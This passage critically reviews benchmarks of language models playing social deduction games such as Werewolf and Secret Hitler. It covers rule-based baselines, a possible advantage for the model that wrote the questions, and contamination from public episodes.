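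Song and colleagues say that Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 0.720 implies errors on about 28% of questions, but without human scores, we don't know how often people would match the reference answers. Gemini would already match skilled players who had not seen the show if they scored 0.70, but it would be far behind if they scored 0.95. Those players could also supply more reference answers, so that any option several of them chose would earn credit.

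### Matching experts with a simple rule

An experiment with Secret Hitler shows that agreement with experts can be misleading. In the game, a hidden team of fascists, one of whom is Hitler, plays against a liberal majority. A president nominates a chancellor, everyone votes on the pair, and if the vote passes, the two enact a policy. The fascists can win by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies are enacted.

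Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, collected about 1,000 games by experienced players on an online platform. He put language models into decisive situations just before a game ended and compared their choices with those of the human experts. He also tested a random player and a simple rule-based program that never bluffs. The program votes for every government when it plays a liberal, and only for governments that include a fascist when it plays a fascist.

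| Player | Chose the same chancellor | Cast the same vote |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 8.3% | 53.8% |
| Fixed rules | 23.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 59.7% |

The program matched the experts' votes far more often than any of the three language models did. Bauer takes this as evidence that language models cannot yet outperform rule-based players at critical decisions. That conclusion applies at most to these three models, all old by late 2026, and matching the experts' vote does not necessarily make a decision good.

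The choice of moments may have favoured the program. A game of Secret Hitler nearly always ends soon after the players approve a government, so most votes in the final round are probably in favour, and a program that usually votes yes will match them. The vote comparison also includes only cases where the tested player had nominated a chancellor from the same party as the expert's choice. That happened about half the time, and in different situations for different players.

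The result is still a warning for WereAlign. The program matched the experts' votes without reading anything the other players said. A separate language model wrote the program's chat messages, which had no effect on its votes. A model can therefore score highly for matching human decisions without understanding any of the discussion. Before crediting a Werewolf model with social skill, researchers should check how well an equally simple rule would do, such as voting for whomever the sheriff recommends.

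Play that differs from the experts' can also succeed against other opponents. In Bauer's five-player games against four simple programs, a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 won 97% of its games as Hitler. Human players won 54.5% of theirs, but they were playing against other people. Bauer attributes the model's success to its agreeable manner, which suits the role. The same manner might fail against experienced players who expect Hitler to be agreeable, so a reference answer taken from human games may be right only for a human audience.

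### The question writer's score

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the WereAlign questions, the reference answers and the distractors, and it got the highest speech score, leading in all five categories by 8 to 11 points. On the two tests whose answers came directly from the game records, it ranked second for votes and fifth for opponents. The smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash ranked sixth on the speech questions, but twelfth for votes and eighth for opponents.

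One would expect this if Gemini models find Gemini's phrasing and reasoning easier to recognise, but also if Gemini-2.5-Pro is the best of the 15 at this kind of reasoning. The vote test is too small to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also had people check that the reference answers followed the MVP's strategy, which can catch wrong answers but would not detect whether correct ones sound like Gemini.

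Helping to create a test does not guarantee a good score on it. Gemini-2.5-Pro also drafted the labels for Kang and colleagues, yet it came only fifth of 12 in overall accuracy on the novice games. It had the hidden roles when it drafted the labels but not during the test, and the labels were single words, so it had no phrasing of its own to recognise. WereAlign gives Gemini more of an advantage, because every option is a sentence that Gemini wrote.

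The questions about motives deserve the most suspicion, since a recording cannot confirm a motive. Gemini wrote the answers to these questions, and models scored highest on them. Models did far worse on a different task, for which Bauer and other human annotators marked persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, in 3,727 messages from 20 games of Secret Hitler. The best of ten models scored an F1 of only 0.124, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels.

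That task was harder because a message could show several techniques or none, and Bauer says the human labels were inconsistent. So the contrast is only a hint that models agree with one another about motives more than they agree with people. A direct test would have a different model rewrite all nine options for every question. If Gemini's lead then shrank, part of it had come from familiarity with its own writing.

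### Episodes that models may have seen

*Panda Kill* has been public for years, so the models' training data may include transcripts, summaries or fan discussions of the games. A model that recognised a game could name the wolves from its training data. Replacing the players' names with seat numbers makes recognition harder, but an unusual series of claims and deaths could still identify the game.

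The scores suggest that the models did not answer from memory of the episodes on a large scale. Memory would help most with role inference, where the correct answer is a fact that any summary of the episode would include. Yet role inference had the lowest average of the five categories, and even Gemini-2.5-Pro got 38% of those questions wrong. The questions were also new in 2025, so these models could not have memorised the answer letters as they might for an old exam.

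Newer models may have an advantage over these because they could have seen some of the questions in training. The paper prints more than a dozen in full. Researchers could compare a current model's scores on episodes broadcast before and after its training data ends. A clear drop on the later episodes would suggest that the model remembered some of the earlier games, unless the later ones were harder.
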